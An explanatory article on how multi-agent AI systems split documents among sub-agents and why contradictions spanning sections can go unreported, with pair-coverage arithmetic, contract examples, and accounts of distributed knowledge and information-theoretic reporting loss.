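# Splitting a task among AI sub-agents and the relations between parts that no sub-agent sees

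## How a task is split among sub-agents and put back together

A large language model takes in text, such as a question with a document attached, and produces a reply. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It searches the web, opens a file or runs a program, then uses the result to choose its next step. Since 2025, AI companies have been selling systems that put several agents to work at once on a single request. The system divides a long document or large task, gives each agent a piece, and merges their results into one answer. This works well when the pieces have little to do with one another, but it is prone to missing relations between them. For example, two clauses of a contract can contradict each other even if each is faultless by itself. If different agents read the two clauses, the system may have no agent that sees both.

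A *worker*, or sub-agent, is a model instance with its own context that receives one part of the task and returns a result. Each instance is a separate run, so five workers can be five runs of the same model on different text. The *orchestrator* is the model or program that splits the task and hands out the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of the research feature in the Claude assistant, calls it the lead agent, and OpenAI's developer documentation calls it the root agent. The *composer* is whatever merges the workers' results into the *combined report* that goes to the user. In most current products the orchestrator is also the composer, but a system can leave composing to a separate step.

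The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. Instructions, documents, earlier conversation, search results and the model's own notes all share this window. A passage outside the window does not affect the answer, even if another instance of the same model is reading it.

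### One request, step by step

Suppose a user submits a contract with eight sections and asks for a list of its faults.

The orchestrator assigns sections 1–2 to one worker, 3–4 to a second, 5 to a third, 6 to a fourth and 7–8 to a fifth, a split taken from *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026), an experiment on contradictions divided among workers. A *partition* is a split like this one, in which the parts do not overlap and each goes to one worker. The orchestrator's context at this point depends on the design. A simple program can cut the text at the headings before any model has read it. A model acting as orchestrator has at least the user's request, and sometimes the whole material. In a worked example in OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API, the user's message contains two sets of release notes, so the main agent has both before it gives one to each of two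 workers.

**Dispatch.** The orchestrator writes each worker a task message. Anthropic found that this message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When its lead agent wrote only something like "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Workers depend on the message because they start with little else. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's current documentation of its toolkit for developers, a worker normally receives its own standing instructions, the task message, the project's instruction file and the descriptions of its tools. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation or earlier search results. The worker on sections 7–8 therefore has those two sections and its instructions, but nothing from sections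 1 to 6.

However, the developer or the orchestrating model can now choose how isolated a worker is. In Anthropic's toolkit, a "fork" is a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, and OpenAI gives its root agent a setting for how much context to pass on.

Each worker reads its part of the task separately, uses tools if it needs them, and keeps its material in its own context window. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of workers to finish. It could not redirect a worker partway through, and the workers could not coordinate with one another. Several products now let agents message one another while they work, but the basic sequence does not require this.

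Each worker returns only its final message to the parent agent. The purpose is to keep everything the worker read in its own context. In Anthropic's example, a worker can go through dozens of files, and the parent receives a concise summary. The five workers on the contract might each return half a page. Information gets lost at this step, and Anthropic compares the risk to the "game of telephone", in which a message degrades as it passes from one player to the next. For bulky results, Anthropic suggests that workers save them to files and send back a short reference.

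**Merge.** The composer now has the user's request, its own plan if it made one, and the five returns. It does not have the eight sections unless it read them at the start or the design supplies them now. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent judges whether the findings are sufficient and can create more workers if they are not. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the draft to attach sources to claims. The user receives one text in one voice, and the composer may condense the returns a second time when writing it. According to Anthropic's toolkit documentation, the parent agent may summarise a worker's report in its own answer, and developers who want the exact wording should ask for it.

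Fukui describes such divided processing as usually invisible to the user and increasingly the default in commercial systems, but gives no count. The companies' documentation from 2026 is more mixed. At most settings, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use sub-agents only on explicit request, although in Codex a project's instruction files can also call for them. At the Ultra setting, ChatGPT can delegate without being asked. The applications show what the sub-agents are doing. With Anthropic's toolkit, the model chooses when to call a sub-agent, based on a short description the developer has written. In March 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the pattern as widely supported among coding agents. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta of a managed service that coordinates sub-agents for outside developers. It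 is unclear how often sub-agents run without the user's knowledge.

### Why developers split the work

The most obvious reason to split a task is that the material is too long for one agent's context. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the software cut off the lead agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent first saved its plan to an external memory. Context windows have since grown, and according to the toolkit documentation, developers can now choose the point at which the software condenses a worker's context, from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Some material is longer still. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the example of a document of several million tokens, which Codex can break into smaller problems whose distilled results go back to the main thread. An ordinary contract is much shorter (a hundred pages is perhaps 70,000 tokens), so when a system splits one, it does so for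 some other reason.

One such reason is that a model's answers can get worse as its context window fills with material irrelevant to the question, which OpenAI's documentation calls context rot. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, published in January 2026, gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, so a sub-agent reads it and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs. Similarly, a contract reviewer with only sections 7 and 8 in its context window isn't distracted by the rest of the contract.

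Splitting a task among sub-agents may not save time overall. Independent subtasks that run in parallel do finish in the time of the slowest one, while a single agent would need the sum of their times. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its research system cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% once the lead agent started three to five workers together and each worker used three or more tools at once, but this compares the system with its own earlier version, which searched step by step. In a 2026 article, Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent doing an equivalent task, because they do so much more computation. It described the main benefit of parallel work as "thoroughness, not speed".

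Developers also want independent judgements. A lone agent that forms a view early tends to pursue it, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that using separate workers reduces this path dependence. OpenAI also recommends using several agents where comparing independent findings improves coverage. The benefit is more limited in a partition, where each agent reads a different section. A mistaken reading of section 1 cannot bias the reading of section 7, but each section still gets only one reading, with no second one to compare it with.

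### What Anthropic measured in 2025

The best-known figures for the whole arrangement are ones Anthropic reported in June 2025 from internal tests of models that have since been replaced. A system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores or the questions, but it gave one example. When asked to name all board members of the companies in the information-technology sector of the S&P 500 share index, the system divided the companies among workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

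Agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat exchange, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In January 2026 Anthropic put this last ratio at 3 to 10 for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens may explain some of the gain. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its account does not compare a single agent with a group using the same number of tokens, so the 90.2% gain does not separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it.

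The board-member question is also close to an ideal case for splitting, since nothing on one company's board changes the right answer for another. Anthropic itself warned in its account that multi-agent systems were not a good fit at the time for work where all agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another, which included most coding tasks. In a 2026 article, after its models had improved, it still advised splitting work only where the context "can be truly isolated", and reported that some teams had spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs before finding that better prompting of a single agent did equally well. OpenAI's documentation similarly favours one agent where each step depends directly on the step before. A contract has many dependencies between its parts. For example, a definition in section 1 fixes the meaning of a word in section 7, and an exception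 in section 8 may override a cap on liability in section 3.

### Counting the pairs

Counting pairs of sections shows how much a partition separates. Eight sections form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The workers on sections 1–2, 3–4 and 7–8 each read one pair together, while the workers on section 5 and section 6 have only one section each and so read no pair. Every section is read by some worker, but no worker reads both sections in any of the other 25 pairs. The share of pairs that at least one agent reads together is the *pair coverage*, which for this split is 3/28, or about 11%.

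For longer documents there is a simple rule. Let n sections go to w workers in equal parts, so that each worker has n/w sections. One worker then reads (n/w)(n/w − 1)/2 pairs, and all the workers together read n(n/w − 1)/2. Dividing by the total of n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives a coverage of

(n/w − 1) / (n − 1),

which approaches 1/w as the number of sections grows. The same result follows without algebra. Pick one passage anywhere in the text and then another at random: the chance that the second falls in the same worker's part is one in w. A document of 40 sections, with 780 pairs, shows how the exact count compares with the rule.

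| Workers | Sections per worker | Pairs read together | Pair coverage | 1/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 380 | 48.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 180 | 23.1% | 25% |
| 5 | 8 | 140 | 17.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 60 | 7.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 2.6% | 5% |

The eight-section contract falls well short of the one in five that the rule suggests for five workers because the rule also counts two passages from the same section as staying together. With only eight sections, such pairs are common. If the sections are equally long, two random passages reach the same worker about 22% of the time, and in more than half of those cases they come from the same section.

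Adding workers thus lowers the coverage roughly in proportion, and the longest documents need the most workers. The rule assumes that related passages are equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Often they are near each other, and splitting the text into consecutive blocks keeps more of these pairs together. In the contract, the five workers keep together three of the seven pairs of adjacent sections, but the definition in section 1 and the clause in section 7 still go to different workers. A system can keep more pairs together by letting parts overlap, but then some sections go to more than one worker.

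## Defects that lie between the parts of a document

Pair coverage matters only for faults that take two sections to see. Many faults are *local defects*, which a reader can recognise from one section alone, such as a misspelt party name, a column of figures with the wrong sum under it, or a clause that breaks the law. If a system divides the contract at its headings, each of these will be fully visible to at least one worker.

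A *cross-section defect* is a fault in the relation between two or more sections, none of which is wrong alone. A defect in a contract is local if the section containing it could not appear, word for word, in any faultless contract. It is cross-section if each section could appear in some faultless contract, but some of them clash when read together and nothing elsewhere in the contract reconciles them. The *span* of the defect is the smallest group of sections that shows the clash. A partition hides the defect if no worker's part contains the whole span.

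A defect can lie between two clauses even when the drafter's mistake is in only one of them, because a reader may need both to detect it. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) gives a simple example from a share purchase agreement. Under one clause, the seller owns 100% of the company's shares, and the researchers altered a warranty so that the seller owns only 90%. The mistake is in the warranty, but a sub-agent with only that clause can't detect it. The same warranty would be correct in a contract where the seller does own 90%.

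### The four contradictions in Fukui's contract

One of the test documents in Fukui's experiment is a software licence and joint development agreement with four planted contradictions, each between two distant sections.

| Subject | One section | Another section | Where they collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) | Caps it at 200% | Exempts data breaches from any cap | A data breach that costs more than the cap |
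| Disclosure | Requires full disclosure for claims | Forbids disclosure for five years, with a 300% penalty | A claim within the five years |
| Forum | Sends all disputes to arbitration at SIAC, the Singapore arbitration centre | Gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination | A dispute about termination |
| Joint intellectual property | Lets each party commercialise it independently | Requires written consent for joint work product | One party selling a product based on the joint work |

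Each of these eight clauses could appear in a sound contract, so none of the four defects lies within a single clause. Some pairs clash more firmly than others, and the forum pair is the clearest case. "All disputes" and "exclusive jurisdiction" are both absolute, and a dispute about termination can't go only to Singapore and only to Tokyo.

The other three need more interpretation. Contracts often deliberately exempt data breaches from a general cap on liability, so those two clauses contradict each other only if the wording of the cap leaves no room for exceptions. The disclosure clauses conflict on a strict reading, but a sentence anywhere in the contract permitting disclosure in legal proceedings would resolve the conflict. For the joint intellectual property, the reader also has to infer that selling a product normally means using or revealing the joint work.

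A worker with both clauses of such a pair could therefore report a possible conflict, but would need the rest of the contract to confirm it. In Fukui's tests, nine of the ten models found most of the planted contradictions when one agent had the whole document, and far fewer when five workers each had only part of it.

### Problems that look similar

Several other tasks also depend on distant parts of a long document, and splitting the document affects them differently. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) calls errors from dependencies between chunks of text "task noise", errors that grow with the length of the input "model noise", and errors in merging "aggregator noise". Splitting reduces model noise, so it helps when task noise is small.

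Finding one distant fact involves almost no task noise. If a user asks for the notice period and it is on page 60, the worker with that page can return it, provided the orchestrator passed on the question. Splitting the document loses nothing here and may well help. On the long-context tasks in that paper, weak models working on chunks often outperformed a stronger model that read the whole text at once. These results don't carry over to finding contradictions, where the answer isn't in any one chunk.

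A total also can't be found in any single section. Suppose all eight sections of a contract provide for payments and the user wants the sum. If the workers know to return figures, each can add up the payments it sees, and the composer can add the results. But if two sections mention the same payment, the composer may count it twice, and spotting the duplicate requires comparing the sections.

In a chain of facts, each link points to the next. For example, section 7 bars sales to any "Restricted Party", section 1 defines that as a company listed in Schedule B, and Schedule B includes the user's largest customer. A single round of parallel work can miss this, because the worker on Schedule B has no reason to mention that customer. An orchestrator that sends out further rounds can follow the chain to its end, though it must wait for each answer before asking the next question. Contradictions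 often leave no such trail. For example, a clause that sends all disputes to arbitration may not refer to another clause that sends them to a court in Tokyo.

An omission can be just as costly. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites the American case *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. In such a contract, every section may be sound and no sections need contradict each other. Adding one clause would repair the defect without changing any other, so the defect has no span. No worker can tell from its own part that the whole contract lacks a waiver, so the omission goes unreported if workers report only the faults they see. If the orchestrator instead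 asks each worker whether its part contains a waiver, five answers of "no" show that the contract has none.

### Hard cases

Some clauses refer explicitly to another clause that they depend on. If section 3 caps liability "subject to section 11", the worker on section 3 can tell that there may be exceptions, but not what they are. These words can turn a contradiction into a rule with an exception, so there may be no defect. There is a defect if section 11 doesn't exist, deals with something else or is itself subject to section 3. By the test above, these are cross-section defects, because section 3 would be fine in a contract with a suitable section 11. They are easier to catch than Fukui's, since the worker can return an open question about section 11. Such clauses can also lead to false alarms, because a worker that has a cap and an uncapped exemption, but not the clause that ranks one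 above the other, may report a contradiction that the contract already resolves.

One mistake in a definition can cause many defects. Suppose section 1 defines "Business Day" by the Singapore calendar, while sections 3, 5 and 7 set deadlines that work only on the Japanese one. This creates three cross-section defects, each with section 1 in its span. In the five-way split of the previous section, only the worker on sections 1–2 has the definition, so no worker can detect any of the three. If sections 4 and 6 use an undefined word in two different senses, the span is those two sections. If the word just needs a definition and has none, the defect is an omission.

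Software has a similar problem with imports, the lines that let one file use code from another. *RepoDebug* (2025), a benchmark of planted programming errors, includes an import that names the wrong class. The error is on a single line, but its effects can spread over several files. The defect is local if the rest of the file still uses the class that the line no longer imports, because someone with only that file can then find the error. If finding it requires reading the other file, the defect is the software equivalent of a cross-section defect, with files as the sections.

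Three clauses can conflict even though any two of them are compatible. For example:

- Section 2 requires the supplier to deliver within 60 days of signing.
- Section 5 forbids delivery before the customer has approved the design.
- Section 7 gives the customer 90 days to approve it.

Section 2 sets a delivery deadline, section 5 makes delivery wait for the customer's approval, and section 7 gives the customer 90 days to approve. Together, they let the customer put the supplier in breach by taking the full 90 days. There would be no problem without section 2 or section 5, and without section 7 a quick approval would solve it.

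Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, use the term "conditional contradiction" for two statements that are compatible until a third makes them mutually exclusive. In their example, the Smith family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, enjoys skiing every winter, and takes only one vacation a year. These statements don't quite contradict each other, as the Smiths might live near a ski slope. Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions generated by a language model. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran take this as a sign that the conflicts are subtle, but the model may also have failed to produce a conflict in some cases. In one published example, the first two of the three documents are identical, so they can hardly exclude each other.

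Splitting a document among workers hides conflicts among three sections even more often than conflicts between two. Eight sections form 56 groups of three, and the five-way split keeps none of them together because no worker has more than two sections. In the 40-section document, each of the five workers reads 56 complete groups of three. Together they cover 280 of the 9,880 groups, or 2.8%, compared with 17.9% of pairs. As the number of sections grows, the share of groups of three that stay together approaches 1/w² for w workers.

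Whether a defect is local can depend on where the headings fall. If a drafter merges the arbitration clause and the Tokyo clause into one section, the contradiction becomes local even though neither clause has changed. A program that cuts the document by length can also send two sentences of the same section to different workers. Whether a defect crosses sections is therefore a separate question from whether the split hides it. A contradiction between sections 7 and 8 is a cross-section defect however the document is split, but the five-way split doesn't hide it because one worker has both sections.

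This question affects one of Fukui's own results. For a follow-up run on two documents, Fukui redrew the partition so that the two sections of every planted defect went to different workers, and verified this beforehand for all eight defects. Workers then found more of the defects in one document, a specification for a clinical platform. Fukui's explanation is that several defects there involve the same pair of sections, so the new partition can place a relation inside one worker's part. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier check, because it implies that the partition left at least one defect visible to a single worker.

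### Conflicts that the split creates

The defects described so far exist in the document before anyone divides it. When sub-agents write rather than read, the split can create new conflicts. The best-known example is in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), a June post on the site of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines a system asked to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One sub-agent gets the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and produces something like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

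Better instructions could prevent that failure. But Yan argues that even if both sub-agents have the full context of the original task, the bird and the background may have completely different visual styles. The request doesn't specify a style, so each sub-agent must choose one without seeing the other's choice. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions give bad results.

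The user's request has no flaw here, so even a perfect reader couldn't have found the conflict before the work was split. However, the composer is better placed than in the contract review because it receives the bird and the background themselves, whereas a composer that merges reviews of a contract may never have the clauses. But repairing the mismatch means redoing one of the pieces. In a large program, the mismatch may also be harder to notice. If one worker writes a function that returns seconds and another writes code that expects milliseconds, the composer has to compare the two files to discover this.

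Workers that only read can also create conflicts, on a smaller scale. If one interprets "30 days" as calendar days and another as working days, their reviews may disagree about a deadline even though the contract treats it consistently.

Yan reports no measurements, and the game is a thought experiment, although the post draws on Cognition's experience building agents. Yan also points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, avoided the problem at the time by using sub-agents mainly to answer questions and never running them in parallel with the main agent. Cognition revised its view in 2026.

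### Defects that nobody planted

Most benchmarks of contradictions in contracts are artificial, like Fukui's. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used language models to plant faults in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 faulty versions. The faults include direct inconsistencies, misused terms and broken cross-references. *LegalWiz* (2025) uses synthetic legal documents and acknowledges that this limits validation on naturally occurring contradictions. Neither benchmark shows how often real contracts contradict themselves.

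Scientific papers provide better evidence. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, searched 18,009 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for remarks about inconsistencies between text, figures, tables and equations. They confirmed 384 inconsistencies by hand, from 353 papers. They also report that reviewers had flagged at least one such inconsistency in 17.0% of the 2025 submissions. Not all of the 384 are inconsistencies between sections. The largest group, 23.7%, are within a single figure, and another 21.9% are mismatches between a figure and the text. A sub-agent that sees only part of a paper could also catch some of these mismatches, because a figure often sits close to the passage that discusses it.

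These real defects are hard to find even when the document isn't split. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 31 complete papers containing inconsistencies from that collection and asked for reviews without mentioning any error. In one paper, the caption describes a part of the system as taking text input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but the automated graders accepted only 3.3% as diagnosing the contradiction. The true rate is probably lower, since two human auditors confirmed just 10 of the 19 accepted reviews they could decide on. In a separate run, naming the figure without calling it flawed raised the rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. So seeing both places isn't enough if the reader doesn't think to compare them. Planted contradictions may be easier to find, since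 Fukui's single agents did far better on them, though the documents and instructions also differed.

Contradictions also occur between documents. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) estimates from a random sample that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. A system that gave each worker its own set of articles would send many of these contradicting facts to different workers.

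*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Ribeiro and Assunção, 2026) reports a study of 509 software vulnerabilities that involve dependencies between functions. Ribeiro and Assunção note that most earlier work had tested models on single functions, where such flaws can be impossible to see. For instance, one function may pass unchecked input to another that relies on the input having been checked.

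*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how common cross-file faults are in ordinary code review. It collected 1,505 review comments on 200 proposed changes to popular software projects, and experienced engineers verified the comments and labelled how much context each one required. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments, 518 required the whole file, and 233 (15.5%) required something beyond it, such as another file or the description of the change. The estimate is rough because about three quarters of the comments came from language models. The labels may also overstate how much context is needed, since GPT-5.2 still produced 42.9% of the comments labelled as requiring context beyond the file when it was given only the changed lines and the title and description of the change. Evidently, a reviewer who sees only one part can sometimes guess what is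 wrong with its relation to another.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) should provide a second estimate, but it gives two conflicting breakdowns of where the evidence for a fault lies in 350 proposed changes. The passage that defines the categories gives 34% in the changed lines, 40% in the rest of the same file and 26% in other files. The dataset statistics two pages later give 66.3%, 21.4% and 12.3%. Each set adds up to 100%, and neither looks wrong on its own.

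## Why correct reviews of the parts can miss a fault in the whole

Suppose all five workers on the contract do their jobs perfectly. They report every local defect and describe every other clause as sound, which it is. The combined report can still fail to mention that the Singapore and Tokyo forum clauses contradict each other. Under four conditions, only luck can get this contradiction into the report:

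1. The defect is a relation between two passages, and neither passage is wrong alone.
2. No worker reads both passages.
3. The workers' returns omit the facts needed to compare the passages.
4. The composer has only the returns.

Therefore, the combined report can name the defect only by guessing.

Suppose section 2 of contract A sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, and section 7 gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Contract B is identical except that section 2 sends all disputes to the Tokyo District Court. Only contract A contradicts itself. Section 2 is sound on its own in both contracts, so a worker that reviews it and returns only a verdict will return "sound" both times. The worker on sections 7–8 has the same text in both cases and returns the same result. The composer therefore receives identical returns for A and B, and however well it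 reasons, it is just as likely to report a clash in B as in A.

If licence agreements often have conflicting forum clauses, a composer could guess by adding "check the forum clauses" to every report, and it would sometimes be right. But it would give the same warning about any sound contract for which the sub-agents returned the same results. A test that uses only faulty contracts can't distinguish this guessing from real detection, so the test also needs sound contracts.

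### Which premises a designer can change

The designer of a review system has little control over whether a defect lies in the relation between two passages, since that depends on the document. But a passage read alone often gives more evidence of such a defect than the argument assumes, because a clause can be sound and still look odd. In the share purchase agreement, a worker with only the warranty might remark that sellers of a whole company usually own more than 90% of it. This remark is weak evidence that the warranty conflicts with another clause, and a composer that receives it can do somewhat better than guess. Similar clues may explain why, in AACR-Bench, GPT-5.2 could produce many of the review comments that supposedly required other files.

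The designer controls which worker reads what. When parts overlap, the same worker reads both passages in more of the pairs, and an agent that reads the whole document sees every pair. The argument also doesn't apply when the split happens to keep the relevant pair together, as the five-way split does with sections 7 and 8.

Whether the workers' returns include the necessary facts depends on what the designer asks for. A verdict on one section, such as "sound", leaves them out, but a half-page summary may include them. If one worker happens to mention arbitration in Singapore and another the court in Tokyo, the composer has the facts it needs to find the contradiction. But a worker on section 2 can't tell which of its many facts matter to a section it hasn't read. A designer can require workers to return facts as well as verdicts, or let them question one another.

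The composer has more to work with than what the sub-agents returned if it is also the orchestrator and read the document before splitting it, as in OpenAI's example with two sets of release notes. A designer can also let the composer reopen the document to check a suspicion against the text.

If any one of the last three premises is false, the system is no longer certain to miss the defect, but it may still miss it. The models in *When Figures Disagree with Text* were given complete papers and still diagnosed very few of the contradictions.

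### What the workers have only as a group

Computer scientists studied a similar problem in networks of machines long before language models. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if the fact follows from what its members know, taken together. For example, if one member knows that it is raining and another knows that the match is off if it rains, the group has distributed knowledge that the match is off, even if neither member knows this.

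Distributed knowledge is the weakest level in Halpern and Moses's hierarchy of group knowledge. Above it are facts that someone in the group knows, then facts that everyone knows, then common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. In contract A, the workers on sections 1–2 and 7–8 have distributed knowledge of the clash, but a report can name it reliably only if some agent knows it. Halpern and Moses call raising a fact to a higher level "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, a standstill in which programs wait for one another in a circle. Each machine records what its own program is waiting for, and a detection algorithm has to combine these records to find the circle.

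Halpern and Moses also point out that the levels collapse into one if all the processors share a memory and their knowledge depends on its contents. An agent with the whole contract in its context window is close to this case. However, this branch of logic assumes that a knower has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, and a language model may read two clauses without comparing them.

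Distributed knowledge is hypothetical, as Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, emphasise. The members only have to be *able* to learn the fact by combining what they know, and they may never do so. Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions, which differ in how the members share information. Historically, there have been two main approaches:

- **Intersection:** the group can rule out any situation that at least one member can rule out, however the members manage to share this.
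- **Full communication:** the fact must follow logically from statements that individual members know.

The definitions differ when a member can rule something out but cannot put it into words. Sub-agents usually exchange text, so full communication describes them better. The difference hardly matters for a contract, because a worker can always quote the clause.

Sharing information can also change which statements are true, so *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) distinguishes between the time before a group shares its information and the time after. For example, "There is a clash and the first worker doesn't know of it" can be distributed knowledge, but it stops being true once the first worker learns of the clash. The clash itself is a fact about the text, so sharing doesn't change it.

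Logic can show only whether the group has the fact, but information theory can also measure how much of the evidence exists only in the combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide what two sources reveal about a target into three kinds of information. Unique information is available from only one source, redundant information from either, and *synergy* only from the two together. Their example of synergy is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The forum clauses work the same way if each names Singapore or Tokyo with equal probability, independently of the other. Reading one clause then gives zero bits about whether the two clash, while reading both gives one bit.

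Evidence often combines unique, redundant and synergistic information. In another example from Williams and Beer, the target has three equally likely outcomes, and each of two sources reveals whether one particular outcome has occurred. In a document review, the outcomes could be a local defect in the first part, in the second part or in neither, with each worker able to tell whether its own part is faulty. Together the workers provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. By Williams and Beer's measure, a third of a bit is unique to each worker, 0.58 bits are redundant, and the last third of a bit is synergy, because it takes both workers to establish that the whole document is clean. Verdicts of "faulty" or "sound" still give the composer everything it needs, so synergy alone doesn't make verdicts inadequate.

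There is no agreed way to calculate these shares. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric alternative. The dispute doesn't affect the forum clauses, because a clause that gives no information alone has no unique or redundant information to contribute, so the whole bit must be synergy.

### How much a verdict leaves out

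The premise that the returns omit necessary facts also has a mathematical form. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, consider agents that each have some private evidence and report only a probability. Their notation is:

- Y is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether two clauses clash. It is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- S is the information that all agents share, such as the user's request.
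- Uᵢ is the private evidence of agent i, and U is the private evidence of all the agents together.
- Pᵢ* is the probability that Y = 1 given only S and Uᵢ, calculated without error. P* is the list of these probabilities for all the agents.

They score predictions by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the true answer. Certainty in the right answer costs 0, a prediction of 50% costs ln 2 (about 0.693), and near-certainty in the wrong answer costs a great deal. The lowest average loss that anyone can achieve with some information is the conditional entropy H, which measures how much uncertainty about Y remains. The *reporting loss* is the difference between the best score from the probabilities alone and the best score from all the evidence:

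Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already had the shared information S and every agent's report would still learn about Y from the evidence U. The second equality holds because the reports P* can be calculated from S and U, so H(Y | S, U) equals H(Y | S, U, P*). Subtracting this from H(Y | S, P*) gives the mutual information by definition.

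The same derivation works if another return M, such as a summary, replaces P*. The returns omit something relevant whenever I(Y; U | S, M) is above zero. The composer can still do better than guessing if they omit only some of the relevant information, but it must guess if M contains no information about Y.

In Chu and Shen's connector example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the customer received, and the question is whether they match. Each type is equally likely to be ordered and equally likely to be received, and the type received doesn't depend on the type ordered.

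| Ordered | Delivered | Match? | First agent's report | Second agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Type 1 | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Type 1 | Type 2 | No | 50% | 50% |
| Type 2 | Type 1 | No | 50% | 50% |
| Type 2 | Type 2 | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Every report in the table is correct. An agent that knows only the ordered type should think a match is 50% likely, whichever type it is. But since the reports are always the same, the composer learns nothing from them. Its remaining uncertainty is ln 2, while someone who knew both types would have none. The reporting loss is therefore ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). More careful or better calibrated agents would give the same reports, so they wouldn't reduce the loss.

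In other cases, probabilities are enough. Suppose three agents monitor a machine that has a 50% chance of being faulty. All three know the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the inspection indicates a fault, the odds of a fault are 3 to 1. A sensor reading of "faulty" multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.3, so an agent with that reading reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%.

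If all three agents report this, the composer can multiply the odds to get 343 to 1, but that counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. A reader with the inspection result and all three sensor readings would get exactly the same answer. For n agents, the general rule is

logit Pr(Y = 1 | S, U) = Σ logit Pᵢ* − (n − 1) logit Pr(Y = 1 | S),

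where logit means the logarithm of the odds.

This rule is valid if the private readings are independent once the true state of the machine and the inspection result are known. The sensors meet this condition because each responds to the machine separately. The connectors don't, because once they are known to match, either one determines the other. Conflicting clauses are like the connectors. The evidence section 2 gives about a clash depends on the wording of section 7, so the composer can't add up the two workers' verdicts as separate pieces of evidence.

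### What happened when language models tried it

Chu and Shen tested this with the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models and a small Gemma 4 model. They generated artificial cases from known probabilities so they could calculate the best possible prediction for each.

In a harder version of the connector task, with 60 test cases, the order and the product also had capacities and temperature ratings. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, the answer was right in 44 cases for each of the three models. When a program instead forwarded the specifications to a model acting as the final reader, the answer was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their 16 errors each came from the format of the reports.

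The score of 44 also makes the reports look more useful than they were. The test cases came from a full set of 64 combinations, of which only 18 are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right 46 times out of 64. When calculated with the exact probabilities, the combined reports also give 46 correct answers across the full set. The reports improved the confidence attached to the answers but not the number of correct ones.

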